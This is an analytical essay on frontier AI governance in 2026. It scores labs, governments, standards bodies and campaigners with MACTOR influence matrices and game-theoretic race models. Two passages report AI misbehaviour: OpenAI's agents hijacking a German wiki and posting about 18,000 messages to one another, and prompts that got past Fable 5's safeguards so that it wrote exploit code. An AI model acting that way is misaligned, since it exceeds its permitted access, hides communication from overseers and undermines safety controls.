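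Governments can also use their purchasing power to press labs. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and courts disagreed about whether the label could stand while the cases went on. Anthropic lost business as a result but did not change its policy, so the dispute is weaker evidence of influence than the June order.

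### The European Commission's new powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the main powers. The Commission can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and require access to it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to misleading answers and refusals of access.

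The Commission first used these powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026) that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect the models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

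On 11 September, after reports of further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. Before ordering measures, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which a company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Its explanation, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), calls technical dialogue with companies a "first tool of choice". By 28 September the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall under these powers.

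Limited staff and pressure from the United States may hold the Commission back. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The information requests show that Trump's threat did not stop enforcement. It is too early to know whether the threat will deter the first large fine under the AI Act, since one would not be expected within eight weeks.

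### What a harmonised standard does

CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards for the AI Act, which companies may choose to follow. Under *Article 40*, a system or general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows the standard therefore does not have to devise and defend its own reading of a vague duty, and an authority that thinks the company is breaking the law has to show why.

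The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the standard reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. CEN and CENELEC control the drafting, but the Commission can withhold the legal effect. The first AI standard they finished, EN 18286 on quality management, dates from 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission had not published the reference by 28 September, so following the standard gave no presumption of conformity.

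So far the standards bodies have had the most effect by being late. Slides from the Council of the EU show that the Commission moved their original deadline from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided that if the public consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional measure.

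The standards still came too slowly for the legislators. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. It postponed the rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, which gave companies at least sixteen more months. There is little sign that the standards bodies wanted this, so anyone scoring their influence has to decide whether an accidental effect counts.

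### Chips and cloud computing

A lab cannot train a frontier model without enough computing power, so its suppliers have leverage over it. But suppliers also depend on the labs' spending, and one that cut off a lab with very large commitments would hurt itself too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

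Microsoft used its position as a cloud provider when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI needed the agreement of Microsoft, which was also its main investor, to convert its business into a more conventional company. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new company and OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Nvidia has mostly used money to exert pressure. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying cloud capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips. The investment evidently didn't bring agreement on policy, since two months later Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, even though Nvidia was lobbying for such sales. Anthropic also trains on chips from Google and Amazon, so Nvidia has less leverage over it than over a lab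 without alternatives.

### What the labs know and who may use their models

Regulators depend on labs to tell them what has gone wrong. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leaders knew about it. The European Commission had received an incident report but would not say when.

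Reporting late may not have broken the rules. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a limit of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to people, property or the environment. Nobody had shown that the wiki posts caused measurable harm. The duty also applies to models on the market, whereas OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the separate attack on Hugging Face. The company therefore had some control over when officials learned of the problem, and possibly over whether they learned of it.

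Access to a model is another bargaining tool. Altman's plan for an international forum would offer countries and companies access to frontier models and markets if they comply with common standards. Anthropic's dealings with the EU show what can happen when a lab withholds access. In April 2026 it announced that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. It later declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, about the risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission's powers from August would secure access if needed.

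*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, after discussions between Anthropic and the Commission. This was about five months after the announcement, and Techzine reported that ENISA still lacked the newer Mythos 5.1. The US government probably caused some of the delay, since after June only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Attributing the whole delay to Anthropic would overstate the company's influence and understate Washington's.

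### Money, lawsuits and staff

American companies can legally spend unlimited amounts supporting or attacking candidates through independent campaign funds. Leading the Future, a fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The donation suggests that Anthropic took the fund seriously, but does not show that the fund had changed any legislator's vote.

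Company lobbying seems to have helped weaken New York's RAISE Act. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After companies lobbied against it, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign in December cut the maximum to $1 million. Hochul also wanted the law to match California's, so lobbying may not be the only reason for the cut.

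Lawsuits have been slower and less decisive. When Anthropic explained how it regained permission to offer its models, it credited technical work with the government and did not mention the customer's suit.

Employees can embarrass a company or deprive it of scarce skills. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and did not resign, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Within days Amodei published his essay on pacing and offered outside evaluators permanent access. The timing fits a response to staff, but Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a coordinated way to pause AI development.

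Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. In OpenAI's case, the letter therefore looks more like employees and their employer pressing the government together than like employees pressing their employer.

Campaigners have little direct leverage over a lab, so they usually appeal to someone who has more. Before the Commission's powers took effect, SaferAI and other groups urged it to use them early. The first information requests followed within a month, although the Commission had already been preparing for enforcement.

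### One indirect route in full

The export order on Anthropic began with researchers at Amazon, who found that certain prompts would get past Fable 5's safeguards. Given those prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. According to Mayer Brown, citing press reports, a US company raised such concerns with senior officials. The Commerce Department then sent its letter, and Anthropic shut down the models.

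Suppose a scorer gives Amazon 2 for its influence on the government and the government 3 for its influence on Anthropic. MACTOR scores this indirect route by its weaker link, so it gets min(2,3) = 2. Amazon also has direct influence, because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. If that scores 3, the total is 5. If the scorer instead gives the first link 1, reasoning that any credible security researcher could have raised the same alarm, the total falls to 4.

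Either way, the calculation treats the government as if it were carrying out Amazon's wishes. But none of the accounts shows that Amazon asked for export controls. The shutdown also took Fable 5 away from Amazon's own cloud customers, which Amazon had little reason to want. An actor may prompt another to act without controlling what it does, and the influence matrix can't distinguish this from control.

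Campaigners took a similar route with California's SB 53. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, officially co-sponsored the bill, which the legislature passed and the governor signed in September 2025. Large developers now have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A scorer might give campaigners 2 for influence on the legislature. The second link, from the legislature to the labs, is probably only 1 or 2, since $1 million is a small sum for a frontier lab. The whole route would then score 1 or 2, and more campaigning would not raise the score unless the legislature passed a stronger law.

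### Where two careful scorers would disagree

The table gives a plausible low and high score for some of the direct influences described above.

| Influence | Low | High | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department on Anthropic | 3 | 4 | Could a longer ban have threatened the company's survival? |
| White House on OpenAI | 2 | 3 | Was OpenAI free to refuse the request? |
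| Commerce Department on Nvidia | 2 | 3 | How much does Nvidia depend on sales to China? |
| Commission on OpenAI | 1 | 3 | Should the score reflect powers held or powers used? |
| CEN and CENELEC on the Commission | 1 | 2 | Does causing a delay by accident count? |
| Amazon on Anthropic | 2 | 3 | Could Anthropic replace Amazon's computing power in time? |
| Nvidia on Anthropic | 1 | 2 | How far do other companies' chips reduce dependence? |
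| OpenAI on the Commission | 1 | 2 | How much could officials discover without the company? |
| Industry campaign funds on state legislators | 1 | 3 | Did the money change laws, or only add to other pressures? |
| Staff on their employer | 1 | 2 | Would the company have acted anyway? |
| Campaigners on the Commission | 0 | 1 | Did the letter affect the timing of enforcement? |

The Commission's range is the widest for a single lab because it has strong powers but has used only the mildest. Legally, it could remove a model from a market of about 450 million people, which would justify a 3. So far it has only required some companies to answer questions, which justifies a 1. Although its own executive order bars compulsory licensing, the White House got OpenAI to hold back a flagship model for about two weeks. It would score below the Commission on formal powers alone but well above it on results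 alone.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They are right to be wary of powers that exist only on paper, but they undervalue deterrence. If companies obey because they fear a power, its holder never has to use it. ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, which may be an example of deterrence, though the two sides had been talking since the spring.

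MACTOR has one cell for each pair of actors, so the analyst has to choose whether the cell shows what an actor could do or what it is willing to do, and apply that choice throughout. Scoring what an actor could do fits the method better, because the strength of its position on each objective already partly reflects its willingness. If the Commission cares only moderately about a testing requirement, it gets a 2 on that objective. Lowering its influence score for the same reason would count its reluctance twice.

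Strength of position does not cover every kind of reluctance. The Commission could care a great deal about testing and still hesitate to recall an American model because it feared retaliation. The matrix should record that fear as the US government's influence on the Commission, where a score of 2 or 3 seems reasonable. Because the Commission has a single power coefficient, this score lowers its power on every objective, including those on which the US government does not disagree with the EU.

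## An actor-objective analysis of frontier AI, worked through

The worked example scores six actors against objectives O1 to O5 as of 28 September 2026: Anthropic, Meta, the White House, the European Commission, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (treated as one actor), and civil-society campaigners (also treated as one). The White House entry includes the departments it directs, such as Commerce. The scores are the author's illustration, based on the public record, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

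This analysis uses six actors, fewer than the ten to twenty recommended for MACTOR, to keep every step short enough to check by hand. As a result, it leaves out OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the American state legislatures.

### Positions

The scores run from −4 to +4 on Godet's scale, where a 1 concerns day-to-day operations and a 4 the actor's existence.

| | O1 Testing | O2 Slowdown tools | O3 Open weights | O4 Industry standards | O5 One US law |
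|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +3 | +3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Meta | −2 | −2 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| White House | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| European Commission | +2 | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| Standards bodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Campaigners | +3 | +3 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Total | +5 | +4 | +2 | +6 | +1 |

Several of these are open to challenge:

- Anthropic and the Commission get −1 on open weights because neither wants a ban but both would attach duties to the release of a frontier model.
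- Anthropic gets +1 on industry standards because it would accept private testers but not an industry body as the final authority.
- Anthropic gets +1 on one US law because it wants a national law, although it also helped pass the state laws that such a law might cancel.
- Meta's −2 on testing and on slowdown tools are both inferences from Zuckerberg's rejection of a coordinated slowdown.
- The White House gets −1 on testing because it opposed an approval agency, though it held back two companies' models in the summer.
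- The Commission gets only +2 on testing because the AI Act leaves the evaluation to the developer.
- The standards bodies get +3 on standards, not +4, because AI is one of many fields they cover.
- Campaigners get +3 on slowdown tools. Some of them think humanity's survival is at stake, but the scale measures what an objective means for the actor itself.
- Campaigners get −1 on open weights by inference from the Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence, and −3 on one US law because it could cancel California's SB 53, which Encode co-sponsored.

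Eleven of the thirty cells contain a 0. Two do because the objective is an American law that does not concern a European body, and the other nine do because the party has not stated a clear position.

No score reaches 4, so the same numbers would also fit the −3 to +3 scale in *Risk management in design process for Factory of the future* (2019), which adapts MACTOR to industrial failures. On that scale, 3 is the strongest possible position, so two analysts could enter identical tables and mean different things by them.

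### Who sides with whom

The first number in each cell below counts the objectives on which two actors take the same side, and the second counts those on which they take opposite sides.

| | Anthropic | Meta | White House | Commission | Standards | Campaigners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | 0 / 3 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 8 / 6 |
| Meta | 0 / 3 | – | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 8 |
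| White House | 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 | – | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 7 |
| Commission | 3 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | – | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 6 / 4 |
| Standards bodies | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Campaigners | 3 / 1 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | 5 / 7 |

For Anthropic and the campaigners, the products of the signs on O1 to O5 are +1, +1, +1, 0 and −1, so they agree on three objectives and disagree on one. The row totals add up to 26 agreements and 32 disagreements, but each pair appears twice, so the actual totals are 13 and 16. Counting by objective gives the same totals, with 4, 1, 4, 3 and 1 agreements and 6, 2, 6, 0 and 2 disagreements on O1 to O5.

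Anthropic, the Commission and the campaigners form one camp, and Meta and the White House form the other. Only two pairs of actors agree on some issues and disagree on others. Anthropic and the White House both favour a single US law but disagree on testing and open weights. Anthropic and the campaigners agree on testing, slowdown tools and open weights but disagree on the single US law.

The map makes the dispute look more polarised than it was. Each of the five actors that take a side on testing and open weights supports one and opposes the other, so every alliance or disagreement over testing is counted again under open weights. Meta's three disagreements with Anthropic are close to being one disagreement counted three times. This pattern results from the choice of actors, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind favoured both testing and open weights, and adding either would have broken it.

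O1 also doesn't specify who does the testing, which obscures a difference between Anthropic's plan for outside testers and the Commission's law, which relies on the developer's own tests. If O1 specified an outside tester, the Commission might well score 0 and so lose one of its three agreements with Anthropic.

### Direct influence

Kiss, Popp and colleagues (2019) give usable definitions for scoring influence in *The Reform of School Catering in Hungary*. A score of 1 means that one actor can undo another's tactical steps, 2 that it can jeopardise the other's projects, 3 that it can jeopardise the other's strategic goals, and 4 that it can dominate the other. They helped interviewees convert spoken answers into these scores, because people who filled in the tables alone had often contradicted themselves.

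The scores below measure what each actor could do, whether or not it has done it.

| | Anthropic | Meta | White House | Commission | Standards | Campaigners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| White House | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Commission | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Standards bodies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
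| Campaigners | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total received | 9 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 36 |

The Commission's row, for example, is 3 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 11, and the rows and the columns both add up to 36. These are the scores most likely to cause an argument:

- The White House gets 3 on each lab because the Commerce Department could send Meta the kind of order it sent Anthropic. The doubtful legal basis of that order keeps the score below 4.
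- The White House gets 2 on the Commission because the Commission may fear retaliation for large fines.
- The White House gets 2 on the campaigners because it can challenge in court the state laws they worked for.
- The Commission gets 3 on each lab for its power to take a model off the European market.
- The Commission gets 3 on the standards bodies because it can deny a finished standard its legal effect.
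- The standards bodies get 1 on the Commission. Their lateness helped to postpone part of the AI Act, but they could hardly threaten to be late.
- The campaigners get 1 on each lab, which stands for SB 53, since the legislature that passed it is not on the map.
- The campaigners get 1 on the Commission for urging it to enforce early.

### Adding the indirect routes

The next table adds the routes through third parties, each valued at its weaker link. The totals exclude the diagonal cells, shown in brackets.

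| | Anthropic | Meta | White House | Commission | Standards | Campaigners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | (5) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Meta | 4 | (4) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| White House | 7 | 7 | (3) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 27 |
| Commission | 7 | 7 | 3 | (5) | 5 | 3 | 25 |
| Standards bodies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | (3) | 2 | 14 |
| Campaigners | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | (2) | 15 |
| Dependence | 24 | 25 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 117 |

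The White House has no direct influence on the standards bodies. Indirectly, it gains min(3,1) = 1 through Anthropic, 1 through Meta, and min(2,3) = 2 through the Commission, so the cell is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The White House row adds up to 7 + 7 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 27, and the row totals and column totals each sum to 117.

The campaigners gain the most proportionally, rising from 3 points to 15, while the standards bodies rise from 3 to 14. The White House overtakes the Commission, which had led by one point on direct influence.

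Part of this gain is hard to believe. The campaigners have no direct influence on the White House, but they get one point through each of Anthropic, Meta and the Commission. Their total of 3 matches every other actor's score on the White House, including that of the Commission, which can fine American companies billions. The calculation counts three weak routes as much as one strong one, and it doesn't check whether the intermediaries would pass the campaigners' message on.

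### Power and the weighted positions

The power coefficient rises with influence and falls with dependence. The campaigners score 15 for influence and 15 for dependence, with 2 on the diagonal. The first factor is (15 − 2) ÷ 117 = 0.111, and the second is 15 ÷ (15 + 15) = 0.5. Dividing their product, 0.0556, by the six-actor average of 0.0702 gives a coefficient of 0.79.

| | Influence | Dependence | Coefficient |
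|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 27 | 15 | 1.88 |
| Commission | 25 | 20 | 1.35 |
| Campaigners | 15 | 15 | 0.79 |
| Anthropic | 19 | 24 | 0.75 |
| Meta | 17 | 25 | 0.64 |
| Standards bodies | 14 | 18 | 0.59 |

The coefficients add up to 6, as they should. The campaigners rank just above Anthropic, a result few people in the industry would accept. Anthropic has more influence, but its score is lower because two governments can stop it selling its products. Nobody has comparable power over the campaigners. The standards bodies have the same direct influence as the campaigners but rank last because they depend on the Commission.

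Multiplying each actor's positions by its coefficient gives the weighted matrix. The White House's position on one US law, for instance, becomes 1.878 × 3 = 5.63. The totals use unrounded coefficients, so some differ by 0.01 from the sum of the cells.

| | O1 Testing | O2 Slowdown tools | O3 Open weights | O4 Industry standards | O5 One US law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +2.26 | +2.26 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
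| Meta | −1.28 | −1.28 | +1.92 | 0 | 0 |
| White House | −1.88 | 0 | +3.76 | 0 | +5.63 |
| Commission | +2.70 | 0 | −1.35 | +2.70 | 0 |
| Standards bodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.76 | 0 |
| Campaigners | +2.37 | +2.37 | −0.79 | 0 | −2.37 |
| Total | +4.18 | +3.35 | +2.78 | +5.21 | +4.01 |

The weights matter most for the single US law, whose total rises from +1 to +4.01 because its strongest supporter is also the most powerful actor. The total for testing falls slightly, from +5 to +4.18.

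An objective with a positive total can still fail. The Commission contributes the most to the testing total, +2.70, but it has no vote on American law. Without that contribution the total is +1.47, a narrow lead for Anthropic and the campaigners over Meta and the White House. Even that overstates their chances, since a president can veto a bill. Totals are most useful when all the actors share one arena, as the six in Paris roughly did.

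When the pairwise sums use the weighted scores, the strongest opposition is between the White House and the campaigners, at 8.4, nearly half of it over the US law. The closest alliances are Anthropic's with the campaigners (5.4) and with the Commission (5.3). Anthropic and the White House have 3.2 of agreement and 4.3 of disagreement. The 3.2 is the average of Anthropic's 0.75 and the White House's 5.63, so almost all of it comes from the White House's enthusiasm. Anthropic would probably support a single national law only if it included compulsory testing, and the matrix cannot record that condition.

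### An actor with almost no aims

MACTOR assumes that every actor wants something and uses its influence to get it. The standards bodies fit this poorly. Four of their five scores are 0, so their influence coefficient affects only the total for industry standards.

Yet by finishing their standards late, the standards bodies helped to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules by a year or more, without wanting to. Adding an objective such as "keep the Act's original dates" would not capture this effect, because they would score 0 on that too, or mildly in favour.

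The Hungarian study contains a similar case. In 2014 the government issued a ministerial decree setting strict nutrition rules for school meals, including limits on salt. The MACTOR map that Kiss and colleagues drew from 72 interviews puts the government in a strong bargaining position with little dependence, and the pupils among the actors with the least influence. Nobody on the map would have scored the pupils as a threat to the decree. But they wanted better lunches and refused to eat the food. Parents, teachers and caterers had little reason to defend it, and in 2016 the government relaxed the rules.

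An analyst might do better to treat progress on the standards as a variable than the standards bodies as an actor. Godet's toolbox allows for this, since structural analysis deals with variables and MACTOR with the actors who control them. The analyst would then remove the standards bodies from the table, along with the influence that others exert through them. That influence is doubtful anyway, because a neutral committee has little reason to pass on one party's pressure to another.

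### Changing one influence score

A reasonable scorer could rate the campaigners' influence on the Commission as 0 instead of 1, reasoning that the Commission would have acted without them. This cuts their total influence from 15 to 10, because they lose the direct point and four indirect routes worth a point each. Their coefficient falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and they drop from third place to last. The Commission's coefficient rises from 1.35 to 1.59 because it now depends on one fewer actor.

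Much larger doubts about a strong actor's scores matter less. If the Commission scores 1 instead of 3 on both labs, to reflect only the powers it has used so far, its coefficient falls to 1.08 and it stays second. By contrast, an actor with only three links loses a great deal when one of them disappears.

The closest published test concerns MICMAC, the structural-analysis method in the same toolbox. In *Sensitivity analysis in the Scenario Method*, Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues took a study of rural areas with 50 variables (2,500 cells) and used an algorithm to search for the fewest changes that would disturb the rankings most, with each score allowed to move by at most one point. Raising a single cell from 0 to 1 altered the rankings in six places. One variable moved from 49th to 45th, but the change nearest the top of the rankings was a swap between 11th and 12th.

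Some sets of fewer than four changes did much more damage. However, the algorithm searched for the worst errors, so the test does not show how often an ordinary error matters. A small matrix is probably more fragile than a large one, since each of the 30 influence scores in the AI example carries far more weight than one cell in a matrix of 2,500.

### Splitting the White House

Arcade and colleagues call the state "a polymorphous actor". The White House's score of −1 on testing is a compromise, because it has spoken against regulation but has also intervened twice to hold back models. Rees and MacDonell treat lasting disagreement about a score's sign as a reason to redefine the group.

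Suppose the White House consists of an economic office that opposes compulsory testing at −3 and a security office that mildly favours it at +1. Their average is still −1. Both offices keep the White House's scores on the other objectives. The security office takes the export powers and has an influence of 3 on each lab. The economic office takes the threats against the Commission and the lawsuits against state laws, which give it an influence of 2 on the Commission and 2 on the campaigners. It also has an influence of 1 on each lab. The two offices have an influence of 2 on each other. The remaining actors have the same influence on each office as they had on the White House.

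| | Original | Campaigners at 0 on the Commission | White House split |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 1.88 | 1.90 | 1.57 (economic), 0.93 (security) |
| Commission | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Campaigners | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Anthropic | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Meta | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Standards bodies | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| *Weighted total:* testing | +4.18 | +3.46 | +2.62 |
| Slowdown tools | +3.35 | +2.18 | +3.37 |
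| Open weights | +2.78 | +3.09 | +4.09 |
| Industry standards | +5.21 | +5.81 | +5.75 |
| One US law | +4.01 | +5.06 | +5.98 |

The two offices together hold 36 per cent of total power, compared with 31 per cent for the undivided White House, although nobody has gained any authority. The total for testing falls by more than a third because the office that opposes it is the more powerful one. The totals for open weights and for a single US law rise because the same support is now counted twice.

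Splitting the White House entry changes the alliances more than the totals. In the original map, two of the 15 pairs of actors agree on some objectives and disagree on others. After the split, seven of 21 do. Anthropic and the security office agree on two objectives, testing and the US law, and disagree on one. The security office is also the actor that could shut down Anthropic's products. An Anthropic strategist would want to know that the same officials are both a likely ally on testing and the most dangerous source of pressure, which the single White House entry does not show.

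### Scoring with ranges

The obvious way to handle uncertain scores is to enter ranges instead of single numbers. Some of Rees and MacDonell's interviewees gave ranges without being asked. The researchers recorded both ends, then reduced each group's answers to one whole number. Kiss and colleagues had enough interviews to report how much people disagreed, but they used averages and left the spread for later work.

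Fuzzy scoring is the most developed alternative. A triangular fuzzy number has a lowest, a most plausible and a highest value, so an analyst could enter the campaigners' influence on the Commission as (0, 1, 1). *A Linguistic Approach to Structural Analysis in Prospective Studies* (2012), by Villacorta's group, argues for such techniques because experts' information is vague.

In practice the uncertainty often disappears before it can affect the result. *A strategic framework for identifying the critical factors of 4G technology diffusion* (2018), on mobile networks in Iran, uses a related method for mapping influence. It converts experts' verbal judgements into triangular numbers, averages them across the experts, and turns each average back into a single number before calculating the total influence, direct and indirect. A generalised MICMAC in *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making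 Methods* (2026) goes further, turning each uncertain judgement into a score and then into a yes or no. Under the 2018 paper's method, with a simple average of the three values, the campaigners' (0, 1, 1) becomes 0.67. They would get one coefficient between 0.46 and 0.79, which would not show that they might be third or last.

Carrying the ranges through the calculation is more informative. The table below varies only two uncertain scores: the campaigners' score on the Commission (0 or 1) and the Commission's score on both labs (1 or 3). The table gives the lowest and highest coefficient across the four combinations.

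| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| White House | 1.81 | 1.90 |
| Commission | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| Anthropic | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Meta | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Standards bodies | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Campaigners | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The White House ranks first and the Commission second in every combination. The ranges for the other four overlap too much to rank them, and no objective's weighted total changes sign. The other 27 influence scores are just as debatable, so varying them too would widen the ranges.

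Ranges for positions are harder to handle because some of them cross zero. Two recent variants of MACTOR address this. *Prioritizing Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Goals from a Multi-stakeholder Perspective* (2025) records support, opposition and uncertainty separately for each actor. *A novel neutrosophical approach in stakeholder analysis for sustainable fashion supply chains* (Karadayi-Usta, 2022) uses a notation that also allows for indeterminate opinions, and it collects the scores from experts over several rounds. Either approach could distinguish the White House, whose position on testing is mixed, from Meta, which has said nothing clear about industry standards. The ordinary scale scores them −1 and 0 respectively.

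Sorting each pair into allies and opponents is again difficult because Anthropic's score on one US law could as easily be −1 as +1. At +1, Anthropic and the White House have a weighted agreement of 3.2 and a weighted disagreement of 4.3. At −1, they have no agreement and a disagreement of 7.5, while Anthropic and the campaigners agree on four objectives and disagree on none. An average would describe neither possibility, so an analyst would do better to draw both maps and ask Anthropic what it would accept in return for cancelling the state laws.

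## Game-theoretic models of labs, states and regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed tools for an international slowdown. A position matrix records this agreement but does not explain why the two companies keep racing each other. Game theory can, by modeling what each would gain or lose if it acted on the shared aim and the other did not. In July 2026, Axios called the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma.

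### Race or pace

Suppose that for every generation of models, two labs each decide whether to race or pace. The payoffs below are invented profits in billions of dollars, with the first lab's listed first.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab paces** | 60, 60 | 10, 90 |
| **Lab races** | 90, 10 | 40, 40 |

As in the earlier testing game, each lab has one choice that is better whatever its rival does. Here that choice is racing, which raises the lab's payoff by 30. Two labs that play once therefore both race and get 40 each, instead of the 60 each would get if neither raced.

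Labs compete again with every new model, however, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Suppose each lab paces until the other races, then races in every later round. A lab that races first gains 30 immediately and loses 20 in every later round. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round. The lab keeps pacing if 20 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) is at least 30, so δ must be at least 0.6. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the lab gains the extra 30 twice, and δ must be at least 0.77.

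The value of δ also reflects the chance that there will be a next round. A lab that expects the next model to settle the contest has little reason to fear retaliation. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however patient the labs are, because a lab that paces while its rival always races only loses money.

A shared risk of catastrophe changes the payoffs. Suppose a catastrophe would wipe out both labs' profits, with a probability of 40 per cent if one lab races and 60 per cent if both do. Racing alone is then worth 54 and pacing together 60, so a lab that expects its rival to pace will pace too. But if the rival races, racing is worth 16 and pacing only 6, so the lab will race. The game therefore has two equilibria, both labs pacing or both racing, and the outcome depends on what each lab expects of the other. With these numbers, mutual racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk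 from both racing exceeds 85 per cent, because a lab that slows down alone gives up most of its profit and still faces the danger its rival creates.

### How large a fine has to be

The testing game assumed that the regulator would catch every company that broke the rule. If it may miss some, a fine deters racing only if:

chance of detection × fine > gain from racing

In the first table the gain is 30. If the regulator catches half of all offenders, the fine must exceed 60. If it catches one in ten, the fine must exceed 300, more than three times the largest payoff in the table.

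Existing fines look small by this test. SB 53's $1 million per violation is trivial, and even the AI Act's 3 per cent of turnover would cost a lab with sales of $50 billion only $1.5 billion. Neither law limits the speed of development, so the comparison is only illustrative. But a lab that expected to gain several billion dollars from a few months' lead would race and pay either fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

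Exclusion from the market is a heavier penalty. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer caught ignoring safety loses its customers and earns nothing. With the payoffs above, that threat keeps a lab pacing if the chance of detection exceeds one in three when its rival paces, or three in four when its rival races. A recall by the European Commission or a licence order from the US Commerce Department would work similarly.

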